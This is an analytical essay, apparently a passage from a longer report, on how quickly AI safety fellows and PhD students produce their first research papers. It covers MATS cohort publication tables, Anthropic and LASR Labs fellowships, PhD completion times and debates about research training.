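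The additional months seem to have been productive. Everyone worked full time and nobody left early. MATS reports that around 75% published their research in some form, such as a paper, a blog post or code, which would be 27 of the 36. The share with a peer-reviewed paper is less clear. MATS gives it as about 57% of the whole cohort in the body of the review, or roughly 21 people, but as 57% of those who had published in the summary, which would be about 15 people, or 43% of the cohort. MATS doesn't explain how it collected either figure.

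Fellows who met the 22 May NeurIPS deadline had done about 17 weeks of full-time research, ten in the main programme and seven in the extension. The review's data run to early December 2024, late enough to include decisions on those papers. Fellows who missed the deadline, or whose paper NeurIPS rejected, might still have been waiting to hear from another conference, so the eventual share with a peer-reviewed paper could be higher.

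Roughly equal numbers of fellows fell short of, met and exceeded their own initial goals. Only 16 people, most of them based in London, answered the survey at the end of the extension.

MATS surveyed and interviewed 18 people again about five months after the programme. Eleven (61%) were working full time on AI safety and four (22%) were doing some safety-related work. The other three (17%) had no paid position in a company, university or other programme. Six of the 18 were doing independent research and four were pursuing a PhD.

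The 17% is a very rough estimate because only half the cohort of 36 responded. The true share without a job could be anywhere from 8%, if everyone who didn't respond had found work, to 58%, if none of them had. Neither extreme is likely, but as in MATS's alumni survey, people with bad news may have been less willing to answer. MATS considered the three cases a partial failure of how it prepared people to leave. It blamed a lack of backup plans, the difficulty of moving from a supervised programme into industry and, for some, insufficient technical skill or research experience.

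The extension lasted four months in 2024 and now lasts six to 12 months. It has also become more common. About 75% of fellows continue into it, or over 80% according to MATS's announcement for autumn 2026. Most people who join a 12-week programme will therefore spend nine to 15 months there in total.

Other fellowships have moved in the same direction. Pivotal advertises *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London*, but about 70% of its recent fellows went on to funded extensions of up to six months. Most fellows complete a research paper or report of 10 to 20 pages.

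### LASR Labs

LASR Labs expects its participants to finish a paper in 13 weeks. They spend the first week studying and criticising several possible projects. Staff then match them into teams of three or four, each with an experienced supervisor. Over the remaining 12 weeks, each team writes a paper and releases it as a preprint or submits it to a workshop or conference. Applicants who met the 30 March 2026 deadline and got in should have had a first paper by 16 October, six and a half months later, whereas Omar needed 14 months.

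Teamwork explains part of this speed. Three or four people working for 12 weeks put in as much time as one person would in eight to eleven months, though they lose some of it to coordination. Each member may also learn only part of the process. For example, someone who ran all the experiments may never have written an introduction. Working in a team therefore shortens the time to a first paper more than the time it takes to become an independent researcher.

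LASR Labs also selects people who can work quickly. Applicants take a skills assessment and an interview, and successful ones have usually done research, worked with language models or started a PhD. According to its latest call for applications, past participants range from undergraduates to engineers with ten years at Google.

LASR Labs papers have a good record in peer review. LASR Labs reported that four of its five groups in 2023 had papers accepted at NeurIPS workshops or at ICLR, and that NeurIPS workshops accepted all five of its papers in 2024. The main NeurIPS conference accepted half the papers from the spring 2025 cohort. LASR Labs counts three papers accepted there that year, so the spring cohort wrote six papers if all three were from that cohort.

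The acceptance rate fell from 100% to 50% when the papers went to the main conference instead of workshops. Workshops are small meetings attached to a conference, and they tend to be easier to get into and more welcoming to unfinished work, so the 50% is arguably the better result. But with only five or six papers in a group, one more rejection would lower the rate by 17 to 20 percentage points. For later rounds, LASR Labs lists its best results but no acceptance rates.

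### The Anthropic Fellows Program

Anthropic announced its fellowship in 2024 as a pilot for 10 to 15 people. Fellows would work with mentors from the company for six months, and Anthropic wanted each of them to produce a paper as first or joint first author by the end. Applications closed on 20 January 2025, and the first fellows were due to start in mid-March.

The programme now lasts four months. Mentors pitch projects and fellows choose among them, much as in the MATS megastream, and each fellow gets about $15,000 a month for compute. In a call for applications due by 12 January 2026, Anthropic reported that over 80% of fellows in previous cohorts had produced papers. In a later announcement, with a deadline of 18 October 2026, it said that more than 200 fellows had taken part since early 2025 and that over 65% had published work from their fellowship.

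The programme could be doing as well as before, because many of the newest fellows had not had time to publish. One cohort began on 20 July 2026 and would have worked until about 20 November, a month after the October deadline. Another began in May and would not have finished until September. If the total of 200 includes these fellows, the 65% misses any work they published after the deadline.

A small number of recent fellows who had not yet published would be enough to explain the whole gap. If there were exactly 200 fellows, 65% would be 130 people. The same total would result if 162 had finished long enough ago to publish, about 80% of them had done so, and the other 38 were recent arrivals with no publications yet. Anthropic gives no cohort sizes, but a programme that took on 200 people in under two years could easily have had 38 in its two latest cohorts.

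The two figures also measure different things. A fellow who finished a draft in the last week might count as having produced a paper but would not yet have published work. But published work could include blog posts or code as well as papers, which would raise the later figure.

Some of the drop may still be real. The first fellows were supposed to have six months, and fellows with only four may run out of time more often. The programme has also grown from a small pilot to over 200 fellows, so mentors may have had less time for each fellow or admitted people with less experience. For readers to find out, Anthropic would need to publish the share of each cohort that had a paper within a fixed time of starting, such as 12 months.

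## How soon fellows publish, and how much the fellowship caused

MATS has released counts of how many fellows in each recent cohort have at least one publication, which is close to the data missing for Anthropic's fellowship. The cohorts began about six months apart, so the counts show roughly how the share of published fellows grows over time. It is much harder to work out how much of that growth MATS caused.

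### Publications by cohort

The count is one of 31 analyses that MATS made of its own records while redesigning its admissions. The overview is dated 10 May 2026 and lists no author. The analyst made the publication table by matching applications to a list of alumni papers and citations. The table doesn't separate preprints from peer-reviewed papers, or first authors from minor co-authors.

MATS numbers each main programme and its extension separately, such as 6.0 and 6.1, and counts each fellow only in the latest one they joined, so the 62% publication rate for cohort 6.0 leaves out everyone who stayed for the extension. Including them raises the rate to 76%. The table below combines each programme with its extension and shows how many fellows had published.

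| Cohort | Start | Months from start to 10 May 2026 | Main programme only | Stayed for the extension | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | January 2024 | 28 | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) | 33 of 51 (65%) |
| 6 | June 2024 | 23 | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) | 57 of 75 (76%) |
| 7 | January 2025 | 16 | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) | 56 of 73 (77%) |
| 8 | June 2025 | 11 | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) | 57 of 96 (59%) |
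| 9 | January 2026 | 4 | not yet separate | not yet separate | 12 of 87 (14%) |

The last column, read as a single curve, shows that 14% of fellows had a publication after four months, 59% after 11 and 77% after 16. If the share rises steadily between months 4 and 11, it passes half between months 9 and 10. Omar, whose preprint appeared about nine and a half months after he started, would be typical.

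The lag is longer when measured from the application deadline. The summer 2025 MATS cohort had a deadline of 18 April and started on 16 June, while the previous winter's cohort had a deadline of 6 October and started on 6 January. Adding these two or three months means that half of the fellows had a paper about a year after the deadline. The summer 2026 cohort waited four and a half months, so at the same pace of research, half of them would have a paper about 14 months after the deadline.

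The share of fellows who have published falls after month 16, reaching 65% in the oldest cohort. A real waiting-time curve can't fall, because fellows who have published remain counted. The drop may reflect differences between cohorts or chance, since a share of 65% among 51 people has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

The table records whether each fellow had published a paper when MATS checked, but not the date of the first paper, which ordinary survival analysis would need. Statisticians usually handle such data by pooling neighbouring cohorts wherever the share who have published would otherwise fall over time. Pooling the three oldest cohorts gives 146 published fellows out of 199, so an estimated 73% publish within 16 months, and the data show no further rise after that.

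The records may run past their stated date of 10 May, so the table may understate how long each cohort had to publish. MATS says the newest fellows had about six months, but its provisional timetable had them starting on 5 January, only four months before 10 May. The overview also says the summer 2026 cohort had just started, and that cohort started in June. If the records run to early July, every cohort had two more months than the table shows, and the halfway point moves to between 11 and 12 months.

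### What the curve takes for granted

Treating the five groups as one curve assumes that they are alike. Mentors' ratings give this some support, since MATS reports that the average stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of ten from cohort 6.0 to cohort 9.0, although mentors may have judged each cohort by the standard of its time. The cohorts differ more in how long people stayed. About half of the tracked fellows in cohort 5 joined the extension, compared with 78% in cohort 8.

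The curve also assumes that MATS tracked every fellow. The table includes 96 of the 98 fellows in cohort 8 (MATS's *Summer 2025*), 75 of about 90 in cohort 6 (*Paul "Lorxus" Rapoport*, MATS's profile of a former fellow), and 51 of 63 in cohort 5 (MATS's *Winter 2024*). Cohort 5's publication rate could therefore be anywhere from 52%, if none of the twelve missing fellows published, to 71%, if all of them did.

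Almost all of the twelve seem to have been extension fellows, since 36 people took part in the 2024 extension and the table lists only 25. Some may have returned for a later cohort, in which case MATS would count them with that cohort.

Finally, the table measures the time to a fellow's next paper after starting MATS, even if they had already published several. A complete beginner would probably take longer. Papers from earlier projects may also count if they came out after the fellowship began, which could explain some of the 12 early publications in the newest cohort.

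### Why extension fellows publish more

In each of the four older cohorts, fellows who stayed for the extension were more likely to have published than those who left after the main programme. Overall, 134 of the 179 who stayed had published (75%), compared with 69 of the 116 who left (59%). The gap ranges from 10 percentage points in cohort 7 to 32 in cohort 6.

Extra time probably caused some of this gap, because most fellows in the 2024 extension were far from publishable results when the main programme ended. But selection could produce the same numbers. Suppose that fellows with promising early results have a 75% chance of publishing wherever they go next, and the others have a 59% chance. If only the promising fellows stay for the extension, the table would show the same rates even if the extension helped nobody.

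The admission rules make this a serious possibility, since MATS required a mentor's endorsement and a research plan in 2024, and both are easier to provide when a project is going well. MATS now accepts roughly 80% of fellows who apply to extend, so much of the selection probably happens when fellows decide whether to apply. MATS reported that 75 of the 98 fellows in cohort 8 were continuing. The 23 who left may have included some whose projects had failed, some who had already finished a paper, and some who had taken jobs that left no time to write one.

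A fairer comparison would use fellows who applied for the extension and narrowly missed it. MATS turned down 14 extension applicants in 2024, which is too few to learn much from.

### How far applications predict publication

The same problem affects the fellowship as a whole, because MATS picks people who already look likely to publish. To see how predictable publication was, MATS fitted a statistical model to application data such as education, technical background and coding test scores. For cohorts 8.0 and 9.0, it added reviewers' scores, including one for previous publications. Given one fellow who had published and one who hadn't, the model scored the first higher 72% to 78% of the time, depending on the cohort, compared with 50% for guessing.

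These results probably overstate how well the model predicts, because MATS fitted and tested it on the same people. The groups were also small, so the true figure for cohort 6.0 could plausibly be anywhere from 54%, barely better than guessing, to 88%. For the three older cohorts, the model covered only fellows who had left after the main programme.

Even a very accurate model wouldn't show how many fellows would have published without MATS. If the fellowship doubled everyone's chance of publishing, people with strong records would still publish more often than others. But the prediction result does mean that the 73% publication rate can't all be credited to MATS.

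### What alumni say

In a 2024 MATS survey of 72 alumni (46% of those eligible), 10% said MATS had sped up a publication by more than six months, and 14% said it had done so by one to six months. Far more (78%) said the publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS.

The 78% can't refer to all 72 respondents, because only 68% had published anything. It presumably refers to the 49 or so who had, or about 38 people. On that basis, about five people reported the larger speed-up and seven the smaller one. If the larger speed-up averaged nine months and the smaller three and a half, the total is about 70 months, or 1.4 months per published respondent. This average leaves out any benefit to people who thought their paper wouldn't exist without the fellowship.

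So most of the claimed benefit depends on the 78%, and I don't think that number is much evidence about the lag. It combines people who thought MATS was probably necessary with people who thought it possibly was. It also concerns a particular paper, but the effect on the lag depends on how soon the person would otherwise have written any useful paper. Omar's paper is about a question his mentor gave him, so it would probably not exist without MATS. But if MATS had rejected him, he might have joined LASR Labs and finished a different paper sooner. He could therefore honestly answer "probably" even if MATS had lengthened his lag.

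In the survey, 30 per cent of alumni also said they would have attended MATS without a stipend. Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist with no stake in the programmes, argues in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026) that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered alignment research anyway. That seems right, but they might have entered later without the fellowship. Someone may be willing to give up several months' income because they expect a mentor to save them a year.

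Individual accounts vary widely. One alum told MATS that writing a research proposal and preparing a short talk took quite a bit of time away from research. Another said the experience had slowed their involvement in the field. By contrast, Jesse Hoogland said MATS had probably brought forward the research agenda of the AI safety organisation Timaeus by more than a year. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, quoted this in a reply to Thomas-Walters.

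MATS surveyed alumni again in the third quarter of 2025. It received 123 responses and analysed the 106 from alumni of cohort 4.0 onwards. About 64% of these alumni reported a publication since MATS, and about a third reported a paper at a top conference. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond, so it treats the results as an upper bound on its impact.

The publication table shows how strong this bias might be. All ten respondents from cohort 5 said they had published, compared with 65% of that cohort in the table. The chance of this in a random sample of ten would be about one in 75. Among respondents from the summer 2025 cohort, 12 of 33 (36%) reported a publication, although their programme had begun at most three and a half months earlier. In the table, only 14% of the newest cohort had one after about four months. People with something to report may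 have been more likely to respond, or respondents may have counted blog posts that the table leaves out.

Respondents to the 2025 survey also said how MATS had helped them. Thirty-two mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Better skills should speed up research, but a stronger CV or a reference may get someone a job sooner without making their research faster.

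### Following the people who just missed out

Measuring the speed-up requires knowing how long similar people take without the fellowship. Nobody has published such a comparison. Thomas-Walters checked 17 AI safety talent programmes, including MATS, ARENA, LASR Labs and Anthropic's fellowship, and found that none had released a comparison group or a follow-up of rejected applicants. Kidd replied that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times, but those studies remain private.

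Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants just above the admission cut-off with those just below it. The two groups should be about equally able, because assessors can't judge promise precisely. As evidence of this imprecision, Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers. The average rating hardly changed over time, but the changes for individuals had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale, so a difference of a few tenths of a point at the cut-off means very little.

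The main outcome would be full-time AI safety work 18 months after the decision, and the second would be publication. Measuring how long people take to publish would also require the date of each person's first paper. If half of those just above the line had a first paper within ten months of the decision, and half of those just below it within 15 months, then an offer led people near the line to publish about five months sooner. MATS already keeps a list of its alumni's papers, so the researchers would have to make sure they searched equally hard for both groups' papers.

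MATS has a natural comparison group in the 63 people on its summer 2026 waiting list. MATS has no single cut-off, because each mentor ranks their own applicants, but it could compare the last people each mentor accepted with the first ones that mentor left on the list. A study of one cohort, with 63 people on each side, could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 25 percentage points, such as 65% against 40% publishing within a year. Pooling four cohorts of that size would lower that threshold to about 12 points. Thomas-Walters suggests pooling several programmes for the same reason.

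Another difficulty is that many rejected applicants apply to MATS again, and people on a waiting list may get a late offer. Chris Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, based on more than 600 profiles from nine fellowships, found that over 10% of fellows later did a second fellowship.

The usual solution is to keep everyone in the group where the first decision put them, whatever they do next. The study would then measure the benefit of getting into MATS at the first attempt, compared with the best alternative rejected applicants could find. Applicants would want to know this, but the comparison would understate the combined effect of fellowships, because a rejected applicant who published quickly at LASR Labs would make MATS look less useful.

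Choosing at random among the best applicants would be more rigorous. A commenter suggested this to Kidd, who objected that even slightly weaker fellows could do great harm when artificial general intelligence may be only a few years away. Following people whom MATS has already rejected avoids that risk because it doesn't change who gets in. It also suits MATS's aim, which Kidd described as getting talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible.

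The results would apply only to people near the cut-off. The strongest fellows might gain less, because they would have published soon anyway, or more, because they get the most sought-after mentors. Almost 18 months have passed since the summer 2025 cohort began, so MATS could already start with that year's applicants.

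## PhD programmes: time to the degree and time to the first paper

*Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD*, an essay by someone who left a German programme in technical AI safety, says doctorates take three to seven years depending on the country. That makes a PhD the slowest common route into alignment research, measured by the time to finish training. But doctoral students publish while they train, and a computer science student often has a first paper within a year or two. That paper counts as the student's first useful alignment research only if it is about alignment.

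### The doctoral calendar

Most American computer science departments admit doctoral students once a year. Applications are typically due in December, offers follow in late winter, and students start in August or September. Someone who decides in November to do a PhD can start about ten months later if they already have references and some research experience, but someone who decides in January has missed the deadline and will wait about 20 months. A rejection delays an applicant by a year, compared with about four months at MATS, which now runs three cohorts a year.

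American universities have also been taking fewer doctoral students. The US government's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES) reports a 9.9% fall in new full-time doctoral students between 2024 and 2025 in *First-Time, Full-Time Enrollment in Master’s and Doctoral Programs Declined* (2026). This figure covers all of science, engineering and health, so the figure for computer science may be different. The fall doesn't necessarily mean that places are harder to win, since fewer people may have applied. In *The 4-Year Ph.D. Is a Design Choice*, Bowman, Eden and Myers (2026) name tight budgets and uncertainty over international students as the two pressures on doctoral education. The second matters a great deal in computer science, where 58% of the people who earned American doctorates in 2024 held temporary visas.

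American programmes usually accept people straight from a bachelor's degree. Students spend much of the first two years on courses and exams and begin research alongside them. Their first project is often part of someone else's, and in many well-run labs they work closely with a senior student or postdoc before leading a project. Later projects are more independent. A computer science thesis often combines papers the student has already published, so the final writing can be fairly quick.

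In Britain, students often do a one-year master's first. They then take few courses and start research almost immediately, usually with three to four years of funding. Most continental European programmes expect a master's degree, which typically takes two years. In Germany and some neighbouring countries, many doctoral students are university employees and professors advertise posts throughout the year, so a newcomer may wait only a few months to start. But if a particular grant funds the post, the professor may already have settled the topic, and it may not be alignment.

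### How long the degree takes

The best official data come from NCSES's *Survey of Earned Doctorates*, an annual census of everyone who receives a research doctorate from an American university. NCSES's *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients* gives three medians for the 1,772 people who earned computer science doctorates in 2024.

| Starting point | Median years to the doctorate |
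|---|---|
| Bachelor's degree | 8.0 |
| Start of graduate school | 6.8 |
| Start of the doctoral programme | 5.7 |

The first measure includes any years in a job between degrees. The second starts when the person first enters graduate school, even for a master's at another university. The third normally starts when they enter the doctoral programme. But if they took a master's at the same university in the same field, or needed the master's to get into the doctorate, NCSES counts from the master's.

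Suppose Priya finishes her bachelor's degree in May 2016 and works until September 2017, when she starts a one-year master's. She moves to another university for her PhD in September 2018 and graduates in May 2024. That is 8.0 years after her bachelor's degree, 6.7 years after she started graduate school and 5.7 years after she started at her PhD university, all almost exactly the medians. If she had done the same master's at her PhD university on the same dates, the last figure would also have been 6.7.

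For someone who decides to work on alignment and applies for a PhD right away, the most useful figure is the third measure plus the wait before the programme starts. Someone who applies in December, starts in September and takes 5.7 years to finish gets the degree almost six and a half years after applying.

The medians change little from year to year. Among men, the median time from starting the programme to receiving the degree was 5.8 years in NCSES's 2022 table and 5.7 in its 2023 table, the same as in 2024.

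These data are good by the standards of this subject, with a response rate of 91.5% across all fields. But a census of graduates leaves out everyone who quit, and it can understate how long students take in a growing field. Suppose a department admits 100 students in 2018 and 200 in 2019, and in each intake half the students need five years and half need six. The class of 2024 will contain 100 people from the 2019 intake who took five years and 50 from the 2018 intake who took six. Two-thirds of those graduates took five years, although only half of the students in each intake finish that quickly.

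European doctorates are shorter. Jurgens (2026), in *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences*, uses an average of five years for North America and China and notes that European students often need only about three. Much of the gap disappears when time is counted from the bachelor's degree. A British student with a one-year master's and a four-year PhD then takes five years, as does a continental student with a two-year master's and a three-year PhD. An American who goes straight into a PhD and finishes in the median time takes only eight months longer.

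The 5.7 years also don't measure how long it takes to learn research. Bowman and colleagues argue that the length of a doctorate depends partly on how the programme is designed, and that programmes whose students finish on time plan for it from admission onwards. Students may also stay longer because they have funding or want another paper before they look for a job.

### When doctoral students first publish

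Nobody seems to have published the time to a first paper for doctoral students in alignment or in machine learning as a whole, and the closest evidence covers computer science. In *Should Young Computer Scientists Stop Collaborating with their Doctoral Advisors?*, Rosenfeld and Maksimov (2022) matched a large index of computer science publications with a crowdsourced record of academics and the students they supervised. The median student published a first paper with the adviser one year after starting and finished the PhD after four. Students averaged between 3.5 and 4.1 papers during the doctorate, or roughly one a year, with the average varying by how closely they later worked with their advisers.

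The one-year median is approximate because the family tree records only years, not months. If a student starts in September 2015 and publishes in 2016, the lag counts as one year whether the paper appears in January, after four months, or in December, after fifteen.

The dates in the family tree are also for the supervision, which may begin later than the programme. An American student who chose an adviser after a year of courses and published a year later would have taken two years from enrolment, but only one from the start of supervision. This might partly explain why the median PhD in the sample lasted four years, well below the official American median, though the sample also includes people from other countries. On the other hand, students wrote between 31% and 51% of their papers without the adviser, so some had probably published earlier with somebody else.

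A bigger problem is that Rosenfeld and Maksimov included only authors with at least five papers spread over at least five years. This leaves out students who never published and students who published one paper in their fourth year and then left for a software company. The median for everyone who starts a computer science PhD is therefore probably longer than a year.

Jurgens has better data for this purpose, although he used them to study where people publish. He identified 1,228 students of natural language processing (the branch of AI concerned with human language) who began a PhD between 2019 and 2024 and had at least three first-author papers by 2026. Most of them had reported their start year, so anyone with the same records could work out how long those students took to publish a first paper. They would have to use the larger group he had before he required three papers, to avoid a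 new version of the same bias. The bias would be worst for recent starters, since those who began in 2024 had about two years to write three first-author papers and only very fast students qualified.

Unlike researchers in most sciences, machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences. The big conferences have fixed deadlines, usually decide within about four months, and accept much shorter papers than many journals do. *Author-Based Analysis of Conference versus Journal Publication in Computer Science* (2018) found that computer scientists who debuted at a conference first appeared in a journal an average of 3.96 years later, so counting only journal articles would make them look about four years slower. Even that average leaves out people who had not yet published in a journal when the data ended in 2016.

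*The State of NLP Literature* (2019) reports that 44.9% of the people who published in the main archive of language-processing papers in 2018 had never published there before. Not all of them were students, and some had presumably published elsewhere.

Studies of other fields show that many doctoral students publish nothing. *On the shoulders of students?* (2011) cites a survey of 54 information science PhD graduates in the United States, of whom only 24 published anything during the PhD. A third of the 54 published nothing over a ten-year period that extended past graduation. *Medical Theses and Derivative Articles* (2017) reports that 43 of the 82 theses in its sample led to a publication. In 29 of those cases the paper came out before the degree, by 2.7 years on average, and in eight it came out afterwards, by three years on average.

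An average time to first paper would describe those 43 people and leave out the other 39. *Accelerating Scientific Publication in Biology* (2015), which compared graduate students at the University of California, San Francisco, in the 1980s and in 2012–14, likewise excluded students without a first-author paper from its analysis of timing. The share who never publish is probably lower in machine learning today, since a thesis there often consists of conference papers, but it won't be zero.

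An early paper may be a good sign for a career. Times Higher Education reported on a study of about 4,000 people with doctorates in Portugal, which found that those who published during the PhD wrote 36% more papers over their careers than those who did not. The students who published early may have been stronger or had more helpful supervisors, so the study doesn't show that hurrying out a first paper makes anyone more productive.

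### Two students with the same degree

These statistics cover papers on any subject. For alignment, the thesis topic can matter more than the length of the PhD.

Two hypothetical students, Ana and Ben, decide in December 2026 to work on alignment and apply to American PhD programmes that month. Both start in September 2027, publish a first paper a year later and graduate in May 2033. Ana finds an adviser willing to supervise alignment research. Ben joins a computer vision group, planning to learn how to do research there and switch to alignment after he graduates. He joins a safety team in June 2033 and puts his first alignment paper online nine months later, about as fast as a typical MATS fellow.

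| Milestone | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and application | December 2026 | December 2026 |
| Start of the PhD | September 2027 | September 2027 |
| First paper on any topic | September 2028 | September 2028 |
| First alignment paper | September 2028 | March 2034 |
| Degree | May 2033 | May 2033 |
| Lag from decision to first alignment paper | 21 months | 87 months |

Ana may have written four alignment papers by the time she graduates, while Ben has written none, but a bibliometric study would treat them as identical. Ana spends most of her PhD doing alignment research, and only the first 21 months come before any results, so it would be a mistake to count all six and a half years as training.

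Ben's lag also depends on when he decided to work on alignment. If he had first thought about it in May 2033, the month he graduated, the lag would be only ten months. Programmes that recruit people with finished doctorates will therefore see short lags, but that doesn't mean a student starting a PhD today can expect one.

The choice of country matters much more to Ben than to Ana. In a four-year British programme starting in October 2027, Ana would still publish around autumn 2028. Ben would graduate in 2031 and have his alignment paper in mid-2032, almost two years sooner than in the American case.

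He also doesn't have to finish the degree before he publishes. If he changed topic in September 2029 and needed nine months for a paper, he would publish in June 2030, 42 months after his decision. Students can take a fellowship partway through the PhD or work on safety on the side, as Marius Hobbhahn did before he founded Apollo Research.

Ana's plan may be harder to carry out than it looks. Many departments have no alignment researchers, and an adviser with a grant for something else may not want a student who works on alignment. A hands-off adviser might allow almost any topic, but Ana would then have to get feedback on alignment from other people.

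### The dispute over what a PhD teaches

Adam Gleave, who co-founded the safety research organisation FAR.AI after his own PhD, has made the best-known case for the degree. He thinks it is excellent preparation for becoming a research lead, someone who generates research ideas, picks the good ones and decides how to respond to the results. He doesn't recommend it for most jobs in AI safety. He thinks someone who wants to be very good at running experiments should join a strong team as an engineer, because they will learn this faster there than in a PhD.

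Gleave's argument is mostly about feedback. Testing an idea can take six months, so a person working alone learns whether an idea was good only about twice a year. An experienced mentor can often tell straight away how promising an idea is. A student who brings the mentor one idea a week hears a judgement and the reasons for it each week, and can learn to predict what other professors, postdocs and senior students would say. A PhD also offers a good deal of freedom and several years of funding, which Gleave considers enough time to try two or more ambitious research directions.

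Gleave thinks the alternatives usually lack one of these things. Independent researchers have the freedom but no mentor. Engineers in company labs, and staff at many non-profits, often work on someone else's agenda, so they get little practice at choosing questions. Gleave estimates that becoming a research lead takes around five years, which he admits looks unattractive to anyone who expects transformative AI sooner. He also sees sense in working as an engineer for a year or two before a PhD, because the student can then start with more independence.

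*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* disagrees that PhD students get much feedback. It describes students working alone on projects that last months or years, perhaps meeting once a week with a supervisor who may not be an expert on their topic. They find out whether a project worked long after it is over. New researchers at a company or non-profit typically have more contact with a manager, and a team to learn from. The essay adds that academics lack the computing power and access to the newest models that some safety research needs, and often don't know which problems matter most to the companies building those models.

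The two sides disagree less than they seem to about the amount of supervision. Gleave's minimum for most people is an hour with a mentor every other week. The student in the essay gets twice that if the weekly meeting lasts an hour. MATS also promises its fellows an hour a week, but that comes to about 12 hours over a 12-week fellowship, whereas 45 meetings a year over 5.7 years would come to more than 250. So the disagreement is about the quality of those hours, and a weekly verdict on a student's ideas is of little use if the supervisor can't judge alignment research. Gleave partly accepts this, saying that a PhD trains people to predict whether a project will work but does very little to help them judge whether the result would matter for safety.

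The essay's other main argument is that people in machine learning and AI safety care more about evidence of good work than about degrees. It notes that the people leading interpretability research at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degree. This is a good answer to a student who thinks a PhD is compulsory, but a weaker one to Gleave, who recommends the PhD for the training rather than the certificate. These two unusually successful examples show that people can learn to lead research without a doctorate, but not how often others manage it.

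A reader of Gleave's argument raised the harsher objection that many PhDs teach bad methods, reward clever-sounding writing over clear explanation, and sometimes encourage fraud. The reader thought almost any other job would prepare someone better than a PhD under an adviser who doesn't produce clear, honest research. Gleave agreed that such labs exist and that students should avoid them. But he thought even an ordinary PhD teaches some basic habits, such as comparing a method with a baseline, repeating a run with different random seeds and reporting confidence intervals. He often finds these missing from the work of safety researchers who have neither done a PhD nor had a close mentor.

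Gleave concedes that selection at admission may explain much of how well PhD graduates do. The same problem affects Rosenfeld and Maksimov's data. Among computer scientists who kept publishing for at least five years after the PhD, 57% stopped writing papers with their adviser almost as soon as they graduated, and only 9% continued to collaborate heavily. The PhD may have made the first group independent, but they may well have been more independent when they arrived, since they had already written about half of their doctoral papers without the adviser, compared with 31% for the second group. Graduates who stop working with their adviser may also just be following a new boss's agenda.

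Neither side thinks the answer is the same for everyone. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* lists several good reasons to do one, including that students get room to have ideas, watch them fail and improve, and that a mid-ranking programme is often easier to get into than a safety organisation. It also advises students to treat the PhD as a trial and to leave if it isn't working. A student in Ana's position who left after two years would have no doctorate, but would have published an alignment paper 21 months after deciding to enter the field.

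### Safety researchers with doctorates

Gleave's impression is that most research leads at industry labs have a PhD, as one might expect if a PhD were the best training for the role. There seems to be no census of the field to check this against. The shares of people with doctorates given earlier, for MATS alumni, ARENA participants and staff at two safety organisations, range from about one in eight to nearly half, and some include unfinished doctorates.

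These groups are small and not very comparable, since a course participant, a former fellow and a staff researcher are at different stages. Even a complete count of who has a PhD couldn't show whether having one helps. Suppose the field has 200 people with PhDs and 100 without, and 7% of each group lead research. Then 14 of the 21 leads, or two-thirds, have a PhD, even though people with PhDs are no more likely to lead research than people without them.

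The share doesn't measure the lag either, because it doesn't distinguish Ana, who did alignment research throughout her PhD, from Ben, who started afterwards, or from a physicist who first heard of alignment ten years after graduating.

Age also complicates the comparison. The median recipient of an American computer science doctorate in 2024 was 30.4 years old. Someone who joined a safety team at 22 would have eight years of experience by that age, so a fair test would compare the new graduate with that person rather than a newly hired 22-year-old.

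## From a first paper to a job and independent research

Omar's preprint shows that he can run experiments, interpret them and write up the results. His mentor supplied the question and would have told him when to stop, so the preprint isn't evidence that he can find a good question or recognise a failing project. 80,000 Hours would call him a contributor and not yet a research lead, a role that also involves managing a team and setting its direction.

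### Learning to choose questions

Neel Nanda's *My research process* (2025) defines research taste broadly, as the judgement behind any research decision that has no obvious right answer. Such decisions include which problem to choose, whether a strange result is worth a week's work, whether an experiment can distinguish between two explanations, and which finding in a messy set of results should be the main claim. Nanda thinks taste combines gut feeling, technical knowledge, a view of which problems matter and enough conviction to survive setbacks. He says talent helps, but people mostly learn taste.

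Newcomers are slow to learn how to choose problems because feedback on their choices takes months or even years. *A model of research skill*, which draws on interviews with researchers, also suggests that feedback is worse in research than in programming or startups.

The feedback is also noisy. Suppose a researcher with good judgement picks ideas that work half the time, compared with a quarter of the time for one with poor judgement. If each project takes six months, both will finish six in three years. About a third of researchers with good judgement will have two successes or fewer, and about a sixth of those with poor judgement will have three or more. So even three years of self-chosen projects can leave an employer, or the researcher, with the wrong impression, and a single fellowship project provides much less evidence.

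Learning when to drop a project is harder still, because people who abandon an idea rarely learn whether it would have worked, while those who persist with a bad one eventually find out after losing some months.

Adam Gleave's main argument for the PhD is that a mentor can comment on an idea long before the results arrive. To get more out of each meeting, Nanda recommends predicting the mentor's answer beforehand and then working out why any differences arose. Learners can practice similarly with published papers by reading the introduction and guessing the methods and results. But a mentor's opinion is only a forecast, and a student who learns to imitate it will also pick up the mentor's mistakes.

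Experience in another science may not help newcomers much with research taste, which Nanda warns often transfers poorly between fields or brings bad habits with it. Employers seem less worried about hiring from other fields. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* found that few candidates have five years of direct experience in AI safety, so organisations look for people who have done excellent work on similar projects elsewhere. A physicist who has run a lab may already know how to plan a project and manage people, but still need time to learn which alignment questions are worth asking.

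A research lead must also learn to supervise. Feedback on this skill is the slowest of all, since a supervisor has to wait for someone else's project to finish. If the project fails, the cause might be a bad question, bad advice or a weak student, and the supervisor can't tell which from one project.

### Too few supervisors

In the last quarter of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. John Teichman, who conducted the interviews, calls the result a synthesis of impressions, so it contains few numbers. Its main finding is that organisations lack senior researchers who can supervise others. Even organisations with money to hire can take on only a few juniors before supervision gets worse. Many therefore look for people who can work with little guidance from the start.

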